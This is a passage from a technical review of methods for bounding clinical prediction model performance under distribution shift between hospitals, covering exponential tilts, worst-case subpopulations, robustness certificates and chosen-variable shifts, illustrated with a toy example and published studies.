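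Dividing one hospital's overall odds by the other's, instead of solving the equation, understates the tilt when the patient mix is the same. For an outcome frequency of 35%, this gives a factor of 1.51 instead of 1.75. The difference arises because averaging over patients with very different risks pulls the overall odds ratio towards 1.

This method needs far less information than individual patients' outcomes, but its range is narrow mostly because it assumes a uniform tilt. For an outcome frequency of 25%, the range was 0.066 to 0.341 without further assumptions, and assuming a uniform tilt reduces it to a single number.

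### The coronary surgery data

Steingrimsson and colleagues illustrate the method with the Coronary Artery Surgery Study, which compared surgery with medical therapy. Of 2,099 eligible patients, 780 agreed to randomisation and 1,319 declined but stayed in the study. The source sample was 430 patients who declined randomisation and received surgery. The target sample was 337 randomised patients who received surgery, and the analysis used only their covariates. Both samples exclude patients with incomplete records.

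Steingrimsson and colleagues fitted a logistic model predicting death within ten years to a random half of the source patients and evaluated it on the other half. Mortality among non-randomised patients was 18.6%, and the researchers let the target's mortality range from half to double that, or 9.3% to 37.2%. Solving for η gave a range from −0.95 to 1.25, so the odds of death could be between 0.39 and 3.5 times those at the source. The estimated Brier score ranged from 0.11 to 0.27.

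For comparison, predicting 18.6% for every patient would give a Brier score of 0.093 if mortality were 9.3%, and 0.268 if it were 37.2%. So the model appears to do no better than this constant at either end of the range. This is unsurprising, because half of the source sample contains only about 40 deaths, and the model has over 20 coefficients. The whole curve also depends on the outcome model ĝ, which was fitted with the same covariates and about as few deaths. Generalised additive models gave similar results, but they used the same small sample.

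The two groups were also much more alike than the patients at two hospitals usually are. All the patients met the same eligibility criteria and had the same operation. The average age was 51 in both groups, and 56% of the target group and 55% of the source group had a history of heart attack. The largest differences were in the coronary arteries, where 61% of the target and 74% of the source had a diseased proximal vessel.

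*Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) reports that ten-year mortality was 17.4% (95% interval 13.6% to 21.4%) in almost the same target patients, 368 with complete records whom the trial had assigned to surgery. The assumed range of 9.3% to 37.2% easily contains this interval. But mortality was so similar in the two groups that the example is a weak test of whether a uniform tilt can describe a real difference between hospitals.

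### Differences that a uniform tilt misses

If a logistic model is correct at the source, a uniform tilt at the target is equivalent to a change in the model's intercept. A hospital could correct the predictions by adding η to each patient's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). The tilt describes one of the mildest ways a model can fail, because every patient's predicted log-odds are too high or too low by the same amount and the covariates predict the outcome as well as before.

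Some hospitals may differ in roughly this way. *Against reflexive recalibration* describes CHARGE-AF, an atrial fibrillation model that underestimated risk at a tertiary hospital. It had been developed in a community population, where the condition was less common. Tilting the outcome rates upward would capture at least part of this error.

The same source also gives an example that the tilt would miss. Some hospitals may record a family history of disease only when the relative's illness was severe, such as a fatal cancer. A recorded family history then means something different there than at the source hospital, so its odds ratio changes. Patients with a recorded history need a different adjustment from patients without one. The same problem would arise if a hospital treated one kind of patient unusually well, or used a laboratory test less accurate than the source hospital's.

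In the earlier version of the toy target where only the 0.10 group differs from the source, that group's outcome rate is 0.30, the overall outcome frequency is 31.25%, and the Brier score is 0.187. An analyst who knows the overall frequency exactly and fits a uniform tilt will multiply all the odds by 1.39 and get a Brier score of 0.161. This is too low because the equation for η spreads the extra outcomes over all four groups, when they are all in the 0.10 group.

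Part of the assumption can be tested when outcomes are available from more than one source hospital. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* gives each source study its own tilt, calculated from the target's outcome frequency. If all the tilts are right, the tilted outcome distributions must agree at every covariate pattern. For a binary outcome, this means the log-odds in any two source studies must differ by the same amount at every covariate pattern.

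A second source hospital with outcome rates of 0.095, 0.182, 0.462 and 0.750 in the toy groups would pass this test, because its odds are double the first hospital's in every group. One with rates of 0.05, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.60 would fail. A failure shows that at least one study does not fit the model, but not which one. Passing is weaker evidence, because the target may differ from all the source hospitals in some other way even if they differ from one another only by uniform tilts.

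The same paper derives sensitivity under a tilt. If the toy model flags the upper two groups, its sensitivity is 85.7% at the source. At the target, it is 81.4% if the odds of the outcome are double those at the source, and 88.5% if they are half. Each source study gives an estimate for the target, and the analyst can average the estimates if they agree. The usual meta-analysis weights are not the most efficient, because every estimate uses the same target patients. The paper's analysis of lung cancer screening data assumes no tilt, so it doesn't test how well tilts describe real populations.

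### Letting each group move separately

A uniform tilt gives a curve with one possible target hospital for each η. The highest point on the curve is the worst case among these hospitals, but the model could perform worse at a hospital off the curve. To find the worst case over a wider set of shifts, the analyst can let the odds factor differ between patients and limit only its size.

The worst case for the Brier score is easy to compute. It has the highest allowed outcome rate wherever the prediction is below 0.5 and the lowest allowed rate wherever it is above. If the odds in each group of the toy example can be anywhere from half to double the source's, the worst case doubles the odds in the lower three groups and halves them in the top one, for a Brier score of 0.198. Reversing all four changes gives the best case, a score of 0.112.

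| Largest change in the odds | Brier score, same factor for all groups | Brier score, separate factors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| 1.5 times up or down | 0.134 to 0.165 | 0.125 to 0.175 |
| 2 times up or down | 0.128 to 0.182 | 0.112 to 0.198 |
| 4 times up or down | 0.120 to 0.237 | 0.091 to 0.266 |
| No limit | 0.116 to 0.591 | 0.066 to 0.641 |

The last entry is the assumption-free range, so the limit on the odds connects that range to the single estimate under transportability.

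The two columns differ only because the top group's prediction is above 0.5. If every prediction were below 0.5, as is common for rare outcomes, the worst case would raise every group's odds by the full factor, as the uniform tilt does. The end of the uniform curve would then be the worst case for the Brier score, provided the analyst set the limit directly on the odds.

Suppose instead that the limit comes from the outcome frequency, and the toy target is known to have the same frequency as the source, 26.25%. The uniform tilt is then zero and the Brier score is exactly 0.147. With separate factors of up to 2, some groups can have more outcomes and others fewer, so the Brier score can be anywhere from 0.117 to 0.186. Matching the source's outcome frequency is therefore weaker evidence of good performance than the uniform tilt suggests.

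### The marginal sensitivity model

The idea of a bounded factor that may vary between patients is older than its use with prediction models. In 2006 Tan proposed the marginal sensitivity model for studies that compare treatments without randomisation. This model limits how far a patient's true odds of receiving a treatment can differ from the odds estimated from measured covariates. Dorn and Guo later derived sharp bounds for models of this type, meaning the tightest bounds that the data and assumptions allow.

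Asiaee, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift*, adapt these techniques to applying a trial's results to a new population. Among patients with the same covariates and treatment, they let each outcome value be between 1/Λ and Λ times as common in the new population as in the trial. They prove that the extreme cases use only the weights Λ and 1/Λ, and switch between them at a single outcome value. If Λ is 2 and the outcome is continuous, the highest average comes from doubling the weight of the top third of outcomes and halving the weight of the rest. A computer can therefore find the bounds by sorting the outcomes, without a general optimiser.

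By Bayes' theorem, limiting the factor by which each outcome value's probability can change is the same as limiting the selection odds, with being at the target hospital in place of receiving the treatment. For a binary outcome, it is not the same as limiting the outcome odds. With a Λ of 2, the risk in the toy group that starts at 0.30 can rise to 0.60, because this doubles the share with the outcome and cuts the share without it by less than half. The outcome odds, however, rise by a factor of 3.5. Across the four groups, a Λ of 2 gives a Brier score between 0.106 and 0.223, compared with 0.112 to 0.198 when the outcome odds can at most double or halve. A limit of Λ on the selection odds allows the outcome odds to change by a factor of up to Λ², so two analysts who both report a "factor of 2" may mean quite different shift sets.

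### Comparing two models at the same hospital

A hospital often has to choose between two models, and the same unknown outcomes determine how well both perform. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences*, use this to get tighter bounds on the difference in Brier risk. They group patients by the pair of predictions the two models make and let the log-odds of survival in each group shift by up to γ in either direction. With γ = 0.2, the odds can be between 0.82 and 1.22 times the source's.

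If the old model predicts *q*<sub>0</sub>, the new one predicts *q*<sub>1</sub>, and the true probability is *m*, the expected difference in their losses is

$$q_1^2-q_0^2-2\,(q_1-q_0)\,m.$$

This is linear in *m*, so its extreme values are again at the limits of *m*. A higher *m* favours the new model when its prediction is the higher of the two.

Suppose the old model predicts 26.25% for everyone, the toy model is the new one, and each group's odds can halve or double separately. The toy model's Brier score is then between 0.112 and 0.198, and the old model's is between 0.150 and 0.246. Subtracting the old model's range from the toy model's gives a difference between −0.134 and 0.048, which doesn't show which model is better. But no hospital can produce the 0.048, because the toy model scores worst when outcome rates are high in the lower three groups, and the old model scores best when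 all four rates are low. Bounding the difference directly gives −0.081 to −0.004, so the toy model is better at every hospital in the shift set, which the assumption-free bounds could never establish.

Choi and colleagues tested their method in simulations where the old model was truly better. Their procedure favours a model only if the whole interval, including an allowance for sampling error, is on one side of zero. Otherwise it favours neither. With γ = 0.2, the direct method correctly favoured the old model in 24.8% to 83.5% of runs, depending on sample size and how many patients left follow-up early, compared with only 6.5% to 19.6% for subtracting separate ranges. The direct method favoured the wrong model in at most 0.1% of runs. The simulations were a favourable test because they used one covariate and nuisance models of the correct form.

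They also compared pairs of models on real data, moving from Dutch to German breast cancer patients, from earlier to later Dutch patients, and from one trial of Wilms tumour, a childhood kidney cancer, to the next. They repeated each comparison with 100 random splits of the source data. With γ = 0.2, in 29%, 11% and 8% of splits, respectively, the direct method favoured the new model when subtraction would have deferred. Whenever either method favoured a model, the estimate from the target's actual outcomes favoured the same one. Because the splits reuse the same patients, these results should be counted as three comparisons rather than 300.

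The intervals also missed part of the identification range too often. They were meant to contain the full range in at least 95% of simulations, but did so in 88% to 95% when 30% or 50% of source patients had incomplete follow-up, and in only 79% to 86% when 70% did.

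## The worst subpopulation of a given size

If the analyst has no covariate records from the target hospital, both its patient mix and its outcome rates are unknown. The analyst can keep the transportability assumption, let the patient mix vary, and find the group of source patients for whom the model performs worst. Without a minimum size, this group would contain only the kind of patient with the highest loss. The analyst therefore sets a subpopulation size *a*, the smallest share of the source population that the group may contain.

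### The average of the highest conditional losses

Let *Z* be the variables an adversary may use to select patients, such as age and diagnosis, and let μ(*z*) be the model's expected loss on source patients with *Z* = *z*. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) considers every group that could make up a share of at least *a* of the source population. No kind of patient can be more than 1/*a* times as common in such a group as at the source. If *a* is 50%, a kind of patient can at most double its share, but it can also be absent from the group.

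The worst-case loss *W*<sub>a</sub> is the highest average of μ(*Z*) over all these groups. The adversary reaches it by adding patients in descending order of conditional loss until the group is large enough, so *W*<sub>a</sub> is the average of the highest conditional losses. Financial analysts call this kind of average the conditional value at risk (CVaR) and use it to measure the average loss in the worst share of a portfolio's possible results.

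In the toy example, where the adversary selects by risk group, the worst half is the upper two groups, with a Brier score of (0.24 + 0.21)/2 = 0.225.

| Subpopulation size *a* | Patients in the worst subpopulation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Everyone | 0.147 |
| 75% | Upper three groups | 0.180 |
| 60% | Upper two groups and 40% of the 0.10 group | 0.203 |
| 50% | Upper two groups | 0.225 |
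| 25% or less | Top group only | 0.240 |

With many covariates, there are far too many possible groups to list. A dual formula replaces the search over groups with a search over a single number *t*:

$$W_a=\min_{t}\left\{t+\frac{1}{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[(\mu(Z)-t)_+\big]\right\},$$

where the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. To see why it works, think of a subpopulation as a set of weights on source patients, each between 0 and 1/*a*, with an average of 1. For any *t*, the subpopulation's loss equals *t* plus the weighted average of μ(*Z*) − *t*. That weighted average is largest when patients with losses above *t* have the maximum weight and the others have none. So every *t* gives an upper limit on the loss of every subpopulation, and the lowest of these limits is exact. The best *t* is the loss that separates the worst share *a* from everyone else. For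 the worst half of the toy example, *t* = 0.21 gives 0.21 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.225, while *t* = 0 gives a valid but loose limit of 0.294.

*W*<sub>a</sub> is a bound for any target hospital where transportability holds and no kind of patient is more than 1/*a* times as common as at the source. The earlier toy target, whose four groups make up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of its patients, has 1.6 times the source's share of top-group patients, so it is in the shift set if *a* is 62.5% or less. When *a* is 62.5%, the bound is 0.198 and this hospital's Brier score is 0.182. The bound is higher because the worst subpopulation has no patients from the lowest group, who make up 10% of this hospital.

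The bound does not cover kinds of patients who never appear at the source, or changes in outcome rates. For example, the earlier toy target with an outcome rate of 0.30 in the 0.10 group has the same patient mix as the source. An analyst who knew this would set *a* to 100% and get a bound of 0.147, but the target's Brier score is 0.187.

Li and colleagues also average the worst cases for different values of *a*. Suppose half of a hospital's patients resemble the source population and the other half could come from any quarter of it. The worst-case Brier score is then the average of 0.147 and 0.240, or 0.193. They prove that the worst case over a very wide class of shift sets is a weighted average of this kind, provided the analyst may also search over the weights given to different sizes.

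### Selecting on covariates or on realized losses

An adversary who could see outcomes would instead choose the patients with the highest realized losses, those whose predictions turned out to be most wrong. The worst quarter of the toy source would contain every patient in the lower three groups who had the outcome, every patient in the top group who did not, and a few top-group patients who did. Its Brier score would be 0.441, compared with 0.240 for the worst quarter selected by risk group. The worst 5% would have a score of 0.753.

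But the toy model predicts every group's risk exactly, so its largest errors are due only to chance. A hospital could have mostly patients with such errors only if some unrecorded factor distinguished people who would have the outcome from similar people who would not. According to *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), the tail of realized losses reflects randomness in both who the patient is and what then happens to that patient, while the tail of conditional losses depends only on who the patient is.

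*Beyond P-Values* (2026) recommends judging models that predict death in intensive care by their most severe errors, which may occur in less than 5% of cases. These errors matter because a badly wrong prediction can influence whether doctors escalate treatment. But even a perfectly calibrated model has a tail of large errors, so the size of the tail is not in itself evidence of a fault.

The covariate version began as a training method in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020), which fits models to minimise *W*<sub>a</sub> instead of the average loss. In the paper's example, the model is a line through the origin. For 85% of the data, *x* is positive and the outcome is *x* plus random noise. For the other 15%, *x* is negative and the outcome is exactly −*x*. Ordinary training gives a slope near 1, with an average error of 0.80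 in the majority and 1 in the minority. The majority's error is all noise. An adversary who selects on realized losses therefore picks mostly noisy points from the majority, which no line could predict, while one who selects on *x* picks the minority, whose error a different line would reduce.

(The word "marginal" is a trap here. Duchi and colleagues use it for selection on covariates, while *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* uses it for selection on realized losses.)

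One advantage of selecting on outcomes as well as covariates is that the shift set then includes changes in outcome rates. In the toy target where the 0.10 group has an outcome rate of 0.30, patients in that group who have the outcome are three times as common as at the source. The larger shift set includes this hospital if *a* is at most one third. But at one third the bound is 0.371, about twice the hospital's true Brier score of 0.187.

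Duchi and colleagues derive an intermediate bound by assuming that an unmeasured variable, such as frailty, can change the conditional loss by at most δ from its value for patients with the same recorded covariates. The loss at a hospital with an unusual mix of frail patients can then exceed *W*<sub>a</sub> by at most δ. If δ is 0.03, the toy bound for the worst half rises from 0.225 to 0.255. Like η in the exponential tilt, δ is a sensitivity parameter.

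### Estimating the worst case

In real data, the analyst sees one loss for each patient but not the average loss of all patients with the same *Z*. The estimator of Li and colleagues therefore has two stages. The analyst splits the source patients into two parts and uses one part to fit a regression μ̂, with any machine learning method, that predicts a patient's loss from *Z*. The analyst then applies the dual formula to the predicted losses in the other part.

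The version that Li and colleagues presented in 2021 stopped there, which makes it a plug-in estimator. Suppose a cautious regression pulls every predicted loss in the toy example halfway towards the overall mean. The estimate for the worst half is then 0.186 instead of 0.225. The later version adds a correction:

$$\hat W_a=\min_t\left\{t+\frac{1}{a\,n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat\mu(z_i)-t)_+\right\}+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat\tau(z_i)\,\big(L_i-\hat\mu(z_i)\big).$$

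Here *n* is the number of patients in the second part and *L*<sub>i</sub> is a patient's actual loss. The weight τ̂ is 1/*a* for patients whose predicted loss is in the highest share *a*, and zero for everyone else. The correction is therefore the average difference between actual and predicted losses in the selected group. In effect, the regression only determines who is in the group, and their actual losses determine the estimate. For the cautious regression, the correction adds 0.039, which brings the estimate to the correct value of 0.225. The analyst then swaps the two parts, repeats the calculation and averages the results, or does the same with more than two parts.

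The correction cannot fix the estimate if the regression selects the wrong patients. If it ranked the 0.10 group above the 0.30 group, the corrected estimate for the worst half would be the average of 0.24 and 0.09, or 0.165. Apart from sampling error, selecting the wrong patients can only make the estimate too low, and the model look safer than it is, because no group of the same size has a higher loss than the worst one.

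Li and colleagues prove that the error of the corrected estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* and is approximately normal in large samples, so ordinary confidence intervals are valid. The regression's error may shrink more slowly, as long as it shrinks faster than *n*<sup>−1/3</sup>. (Halving an error takes four times as many patients at the first rate and eight times as many at the second.) But the regression has to be this accurate for every kind of patient, which is hard to achieve when *Z* contains many variables. The conditional losses must also be spread smoothly around the threshold, so the theorem would not apply to the toy example, where they take only four values.

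They also derive error limits for finite samples. These are proportional to 1/*a*, so the limit for the worst 5% is ten times as wide as the limit for the worst half. One limit depends on how well the regression predicts losses in new patients, not on how many variables it uses, so the analyst can use large neural networks.

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria proposed a similar estimator that estimates the threshold *t* on separate data instead of finding the value that minimizes the dual formula. Li and colleagues argue that the proof for this estimator is wrong and that the estimator does not appear to remove the first-order error. In practice the two estimators should usually give similar numbers, because the dual formula is nearly flat around its minimum and a small error in *t* barely changes the result.

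### The certificate of robustness

A hospital may find it easier to state the highest loss it would accept than to choose *a*. Li and colleagues then reverse the calculation to find

$$a^{*}=\inf\{a: W_a\le \text{highest acceptable loss}\}.$$

They call *a*\* a certificate of robustness. Every subpopulation larger than *a*\* has an acceptable loss, so a smaller value is better.

Suppose the highest acceptable Brier score in the toy example is 0.20. For sizes between 50% and 75%, the worst subpopulation contains the upper two groups and part of the 0.10 group, which gives

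$$W_a=\frac{0.25\times0.24+0.25\times0.21+(a-0.5)\times0.09}{a}=0.09+\frac{0.0675}{a}.$$

The worst-case Brier score equals 0.20 when *a* is 61.4%. Every subpopulation larger than that fraction of the source therefore has a Brier score below 0.20, but some smaller ones do not. The certificate covers target hospitals where no risk group is more than 1.63 times as common as at the source.

The certificate can be very sensitive to the acceptable loss. It is 52% when the acceptable loss is 0.22 and 37.5% when it is 0.23. At 0.24 the certificate is zero, because no group of any size has a higher loss. Two committees with almost the same standard could therefore judge the model very differently.

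Since *W*<sub>a</sub> falls as *a* rises, a computer can find the certificate by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. Very small certificates are hard to estimate because they depend on very few patients, so in the theorem of Li and colleagues the analyst sets a floor. With high probability, either the true certificate is below the floor, or the estimate is within a stated percentage of the true value. This percentage is large if the highest losses are only slightly above the threshold.

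### Tests on warfarin doses and satellite images

Li and colleagues first tried the two-stage estimator on simulated data in which the relation between covariates and labels reversed for 5% of cases. The true loss in the worst 30% was 0.647, and the estimates approached it as the sample grew from 1,000 to 256,000.

Their medical example uses records of 4,788 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can differ tenfold between patients. They compared linear regression, ridge regression (linear regression with shrunken coefficients), random forests and XGBoost (which combines many decision trees). The models predicted the square root of the dose, and subpopulations could be defined using every recorded feature, including genetic markers. Linear regression performed about as well as the other models on the worst subpopulation of every size, down to 5% of patients. But in that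 worst 5%, the squared error was up to six times the average.

The comparison supports choosing the simplest model. It is not evidence about how the models would perform at another hospital, because every patient came from the same dataset.

The satellite experiment does include a later population. The task was to sort images into 62 kinds of land use. Li and colleagues estimated worst-case losses on images from before 2014, then checked performance on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. They measured cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

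Four models each had an accuracy of about 60% on the older images. A DenseNet trained to rely on patterns that stay the same across settings had the lowest average loss, at 2.44, but a model based on CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images, had the best worst-case estimates. On the later images, the CLIP model had a loss of 2.84 and an accuracy of 56%, compared with 2.94 and 51% for the DenseNet. The difference in accuracy was larger for images from Africa, where the CLIP model reached 38% and the DenseNet 31%.

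Two further comparisons matched versions of the CLIP model with weaker networks of similar accuracy:

| Model | Average loss, older images | Estimated loss, worst 10% | Average loss, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, first version | 2.84 | 3.47 | 2.85 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.84 | 5.05 | 3.36 |
| CLIP, second version | 3.07 | 3.54 | 3.08 |
| VGG-11 | 3.06 | 6.07 | 3.68 |

Unlike the average losses, the worst-case estimates rank all four models correctly by their loss on the later images. They greatly overestimate that loss for ResNet-18 and VGG-11, as expected of a worst case, because the later images were not chosen to be difficult.

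These results are weaker evidence than they look. A version of the same model won every comparison, so together they are close to a single observation. The CLIP model in the main comparison originally had an average loss of only 1.6, which would have made it the obvious choice. Li and colleagues deliberately rescaled its predictions to raise this to 2.78, matching the worst of the other models. If the rescaling made its predictions less confident, it would also have reduced the extreme losses on which *W*<sub>a</sub> depends. But rescaling can't explain why the CLIP model was also the most accurate on the later images, because it doesn't change which class a model ranks first.

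The satellite estimates are also averages of the uncorrected estimator. Li and colleagues found that the regression underestimated the most extreme losses, especially for the models that CLIP was compared with. The ranking of the models is probably right, but the estimated losses in the worst 10% are probably too low.

### How the choice of variables changes the answer

The same model and patients can give very different bounds, depending on what the adversary may select on. In the toy example:

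| Variables for selection | Worst half | Worst quarter |
|---|---|---|
| A variable unrelated to the loss | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| Predicted risk above or below 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Risk group | 0.225 | 0.240 |
| Outcome | 0.220 | 0.352 |
| Risk group and outcome | 0.281 | 0.441 |

Letting the adversary select on another variable can never reduce *W*<sub>a</sub>, because the adversary can ignore it. In the satellite experiment, selecting on region and year gave less pessimistic results than selecting on all the information about each image, such as its location and cloud cover. Adding the correct land-use class, which corresponds to the patient's outcome in a hospital, made the worst case much worse.

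Some problems with a model show up only when variables are considered together. In the warfarin data, the errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either one alone. Ordinary subgroup checks can miss this. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* reports that the subgroup analyses in submissions to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally require developers to know beforehand which groups matter. Regulators have taken an interest in searching for groups automatically. FDA staff co-wrote *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024), which is about finding patients for whom a model may underperform.

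A long list of variables makes the regression harder to fit, and the worst subpopulation may have a combination of traits that no hospital would specialise in. But if the list is too short, patients with the same *Z* may have different average losses at the two hospitals, in which case the bound no longer applies. An analyst can also let some variables shift while holding others fixed.

### Whether the worst group is only harder to predict

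A high loss in the worst subpopulation may have nothing to do with the quality of the model. If a group has a true risk of *m* and the model predicts *p*, the conditional Brier loss is

$$m(1-m)+(p-m)^2.$$

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the model predicted the group's risk exactly. Better predictions could remove only the second term, which is the model's error. In the toy example the second term is zero in every group, so the Brier score of 0.225 in the worst half comes entirely from uncertain outcomes. More generally, if a model is well calibrated and every risk is below 0.5, the worst subpopulation consists of the patients at highest risk.

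Hospital data show the same pattern. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, predicted death in hospital, among other outcomes, for 212,140 patients at Stanford. With few exceptions, groups with higher death rates had higher cross-entropy loss. The death rate was 0.6% among patients aged 30 to 44 and 4.1% among those aged 75 to 89. Predicting each group's own death rate for every patient in it would give a loss of about 0.04 for the younger group and 0.17 for the older one, so the older group would look worse under almost any sensible model.

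The losses had little to do with how well the model ranked patients within each group. The AUROC was 0.73 both for patients aged 75 to 89 and for those aged 18 to 29, whose death rate was only 0.7%. A search for the highest loss would have found the oldest patients and missed the youngest, although the AUROC estimate for the youngest is imprecise because so few of them died.

Pfohl and colleagues tried subtracting the part of each group's loss that is due to its outcome frequency. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) avoids the problem by searching for groups whose predicted risks differ from their observed outcomes. In the toy source, this search would find nothing wrong in any risk group. But if doctors successfully treat high-risk patients, a model that correctly predicted what their risk would be without treatment will seem to have overestimated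 it.

How much of a loss is unavoidable also depends on what data the hospital records. Suppose half of the top toy group is frail, with a true risk of 0.90, and the other half has a risk of 0.30. The model predicts 0.60 for everyone, which is right on average but misses each patient's true risk by 0.30. An analyst with data on frailty would find that 0.09 of the group's loss of 0.24 is avoidable, while an analyst without those data would conclude that none of the loss is avoidable.

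The objection matters less if the hospital only wants to know how accurate the predictions will be, because uncertain outcomes lower accuracy whatever causes the uncertainty. To decide whether to use the model, the hospital can apply the same method to the difference in loss between the model and its current practice. The toy model's loss is lower than that of a flat 26.25% prediction by 0.045, 0.026, 0.001 and 0.114 in the four groups, from lowest risk to highest. The model therefore helps most in the highest-risk group, even though its loss is also highest there. The half of patients it helps least are those in the 0.10 and 0.30 groups, where its advantage averages 0.014.

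### Training for the worst case

If the worst group's loss is mostly unavoidable, training a model to reduce it should not help much. Pfohl and colleagues tested this with five prediction tasks on the Stanford records and two intensive care databases, MIMIC-III (21,139 patients) and eICU (30,680 patients). They grouped patients by age, sex, or race and ethnicity. They compared ordinary training on everyone with training a separate model for each group, sampling the groups equally, choosing a model by its performance on its worst group, and several methods that directly train the model to do better on the worst group.

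With few exceptions, no other training method did better than ordinary training, either overall or for any group, including the worst-performing one. In models predicting in-hospital death at Stanford, equal sampling reduced the average calibration error for Black patients from 0.0065 to 0.0030. Direct worst-case training across age groups slightly improved calibration for the oldest patients but tended to increase losses for younger ones.

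This 2021 study used large datasets, mostly flexible models, and groups defined by one characteristic at a time. It did not test the method of Duchi and colleagues, which searches over all subpopulations of a given size and outperformed ordinary training in their own simulations. That method requires a calculation with *n*² variables at every training step, which is one reason Li and colleagues chose to evaluate models instead of training them.

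Researchers still train models to perform well in the worst case. *Leakage-Controlled Multimodal Learning for Diagnosis and Progression Prediction in Alzheimer's Disease Research* (2026) adds a CVaR penalty for the 30% of groups with the highest losses. It applies the penalty once to three research cohorts and once to five categories of other illnesses. Because 30% of three cohorts is about one cohort, the first penalty is roughly the loss in the worst cohort.

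Pfohl and colleagues suggest that hospitals that want better predictions for a particular group may need to collect data on more of its patients or record characteristics that make the outcome less uncertain. In the toy example, retraining on the same covariates cannot improve the worst half's Brier score of 0.225, because the predictions already match the outcome rates. If the hospital recorded frailty and the model predicted 0.90 and 0.30 for the two halves of the top group, the worst half's score would fall to 0.180.

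## Shifts in chosen clinical variables

The worst subpopulation of a given size can differ from the source population in every variable the adversary selects on. A hospital often knows that it doesn't have some of these differences. For example, its patients may be about as old as the source's and about as likely to have sepsis, while its doctors order twice as many blood tests. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore let the analyst restrict the search to shifts in chosen variables.

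### Fixed, changeable and dependent variables

The analyst divides the recorded variables, including the outcome, into three sets. Fixed variables *F* keep their source distribution. Changeable variables *C* may become more or less common among patients with the same fixed variables. The rest are dependent variables *D*, whose distribution among patients with the same *F* and *C* stays as it was. The source distribution is then a product of three factors,

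$$P(F)\;P(C\mid F)\;P(D\mid C,F),$$

and only the middle one may change.

Suppose the four toy risk groups come from two variables, age and whether a doctor ordered a lactate test (a blood test used in diagnosing sepsis). Younger patients have a predicted risk of 0.05 without a test and 0.10 with one. Older patients have a predicted risk of 0.30 without a test and 0.60 with one. The worst half of the source population is then the older patients, with a Brier score of 0.225. If the mix of ages is fixed and only test ordering can change, the worst case is that every patient is tested, which gives a Brier score of (0.09 + 0.24)/2 = 0.165.

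Subbaswamy and colleagues found a similar effect in a real diagnostic model. The worst 60% of patients had a very different age distribution from the full sample when all the covariates could shift, but the same age distribution as the full sample when only test ordering could shift.

Fixing age alone is not enough, however. If every patient in the toy example is tested and tested patients keep their outcome rates, the overall outcome frequency rises from 26.25% to 35%. But ordering more blood tests does not make patients sicker. A hospital that tests more freely will test healthier patients, so the outcome rate among tested patients should fall.

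The remedy is to fix the outcome as well, so that the adversary can change only how often doctors test patients of a given age who do or do not have the outcome. The table compares the worst-case Brier scores:

| Subpopulation size *a* | Age and testing may shift | Testing may shift, age fixed | Testing may shift, age and outcome fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| 75% | 0.180 | 0.153 | 0.165 |
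| 50% | 0.225 | 0.165 | 0.201 |
| 25% | 0.240 | 0.165 | 0.248 |

The last column is higher than the one before it because the adversary can now change testing rates separately for patients with and without the outcome. At a size of 50%, testing falls from 67% to 33% among patients with the outcome and rises from 44% to 88% among those without it. As a result, the true risk for older patients with a test falls from 60% at the source to 27%, while the risk for those without one rises from 30% to 67%. The transportability assumption is false at this hospital, so neither reweighting nor the worst-case search over covariates would have covered this shift.

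The choice of fixed variables also determines whether the shift describes a change a hospital could make. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that a shift in one variable is equivalent to a change in the policy that generates it if the records contain every common cause and *F* contains every variable that the shifted one does not affect. For test ordering, these would include the vital signs taken beforehand. If doctors order lactate tests for patients with a racing heart and the analyst leaves heart rate out of *F*, a modeled rise in testing will also increase the proportion of patients with a racing heart.

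### The worst case with some variables fixed

Let μ(*c*, *f*) be the conditional loss among source patients with changeable variables *c* and fixed variables *f*, and let *h*(*c*, *f*) be the share of these patients that the adversary selects, from 0 to 1. The worst-case loss is

$$R_a=\max_h\;\frac{1}{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[h(C,F)\,\mu(C,F)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[h(C,F)\mid F\big]=a.$$

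The constraint keeps *F* fixed by requiring the adversary to select the same share *a* of every kind of patient that the fixed variables define. Each kind is then as common in the subpopulation as at the source. Without this constraint, the result would be the conditional value at risk of the conditional losses, as before.

The dual formula changes in one respect. The single threshold *t* becomes a function η, with a separate threshold for each kind of patient:

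$$R_a=\min_{\eta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\left[\eta(F)+\frac{1}{a}\big(\mu(C,F)-\eta(F)\big)_+\right].$$

The best η(*f*) is a conditional quantile, the loss that separates the worst share *a* of patients with fixed variables *f* from the others. In the toy example with age fixed and a size of 50%, thresholds of 0.0475 for younger patients and 0.21 for older ones give worst-case losses of 0.09 and 0.24, which average 0.165. Using a threshold of 0.21 for everyone would give a valid but loose limit of 0.225.

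### Estimating the worst case

Subbaswamy and colleagues' estimator uses cross-fitting, which means it assesses each patient with models fitted only to other patients' records. It has four steps.

1. Split the source patients into *K* parts, and set one part aside.
2. With the patients in the other parts, fit a regression μ̂ that predicts a patient's loss from *C* and *F*.
3. With the same patients, fit a quantile regression η̂ that predicts, from *F* alone, the threshold for the highest share *a* of the predicted losses.
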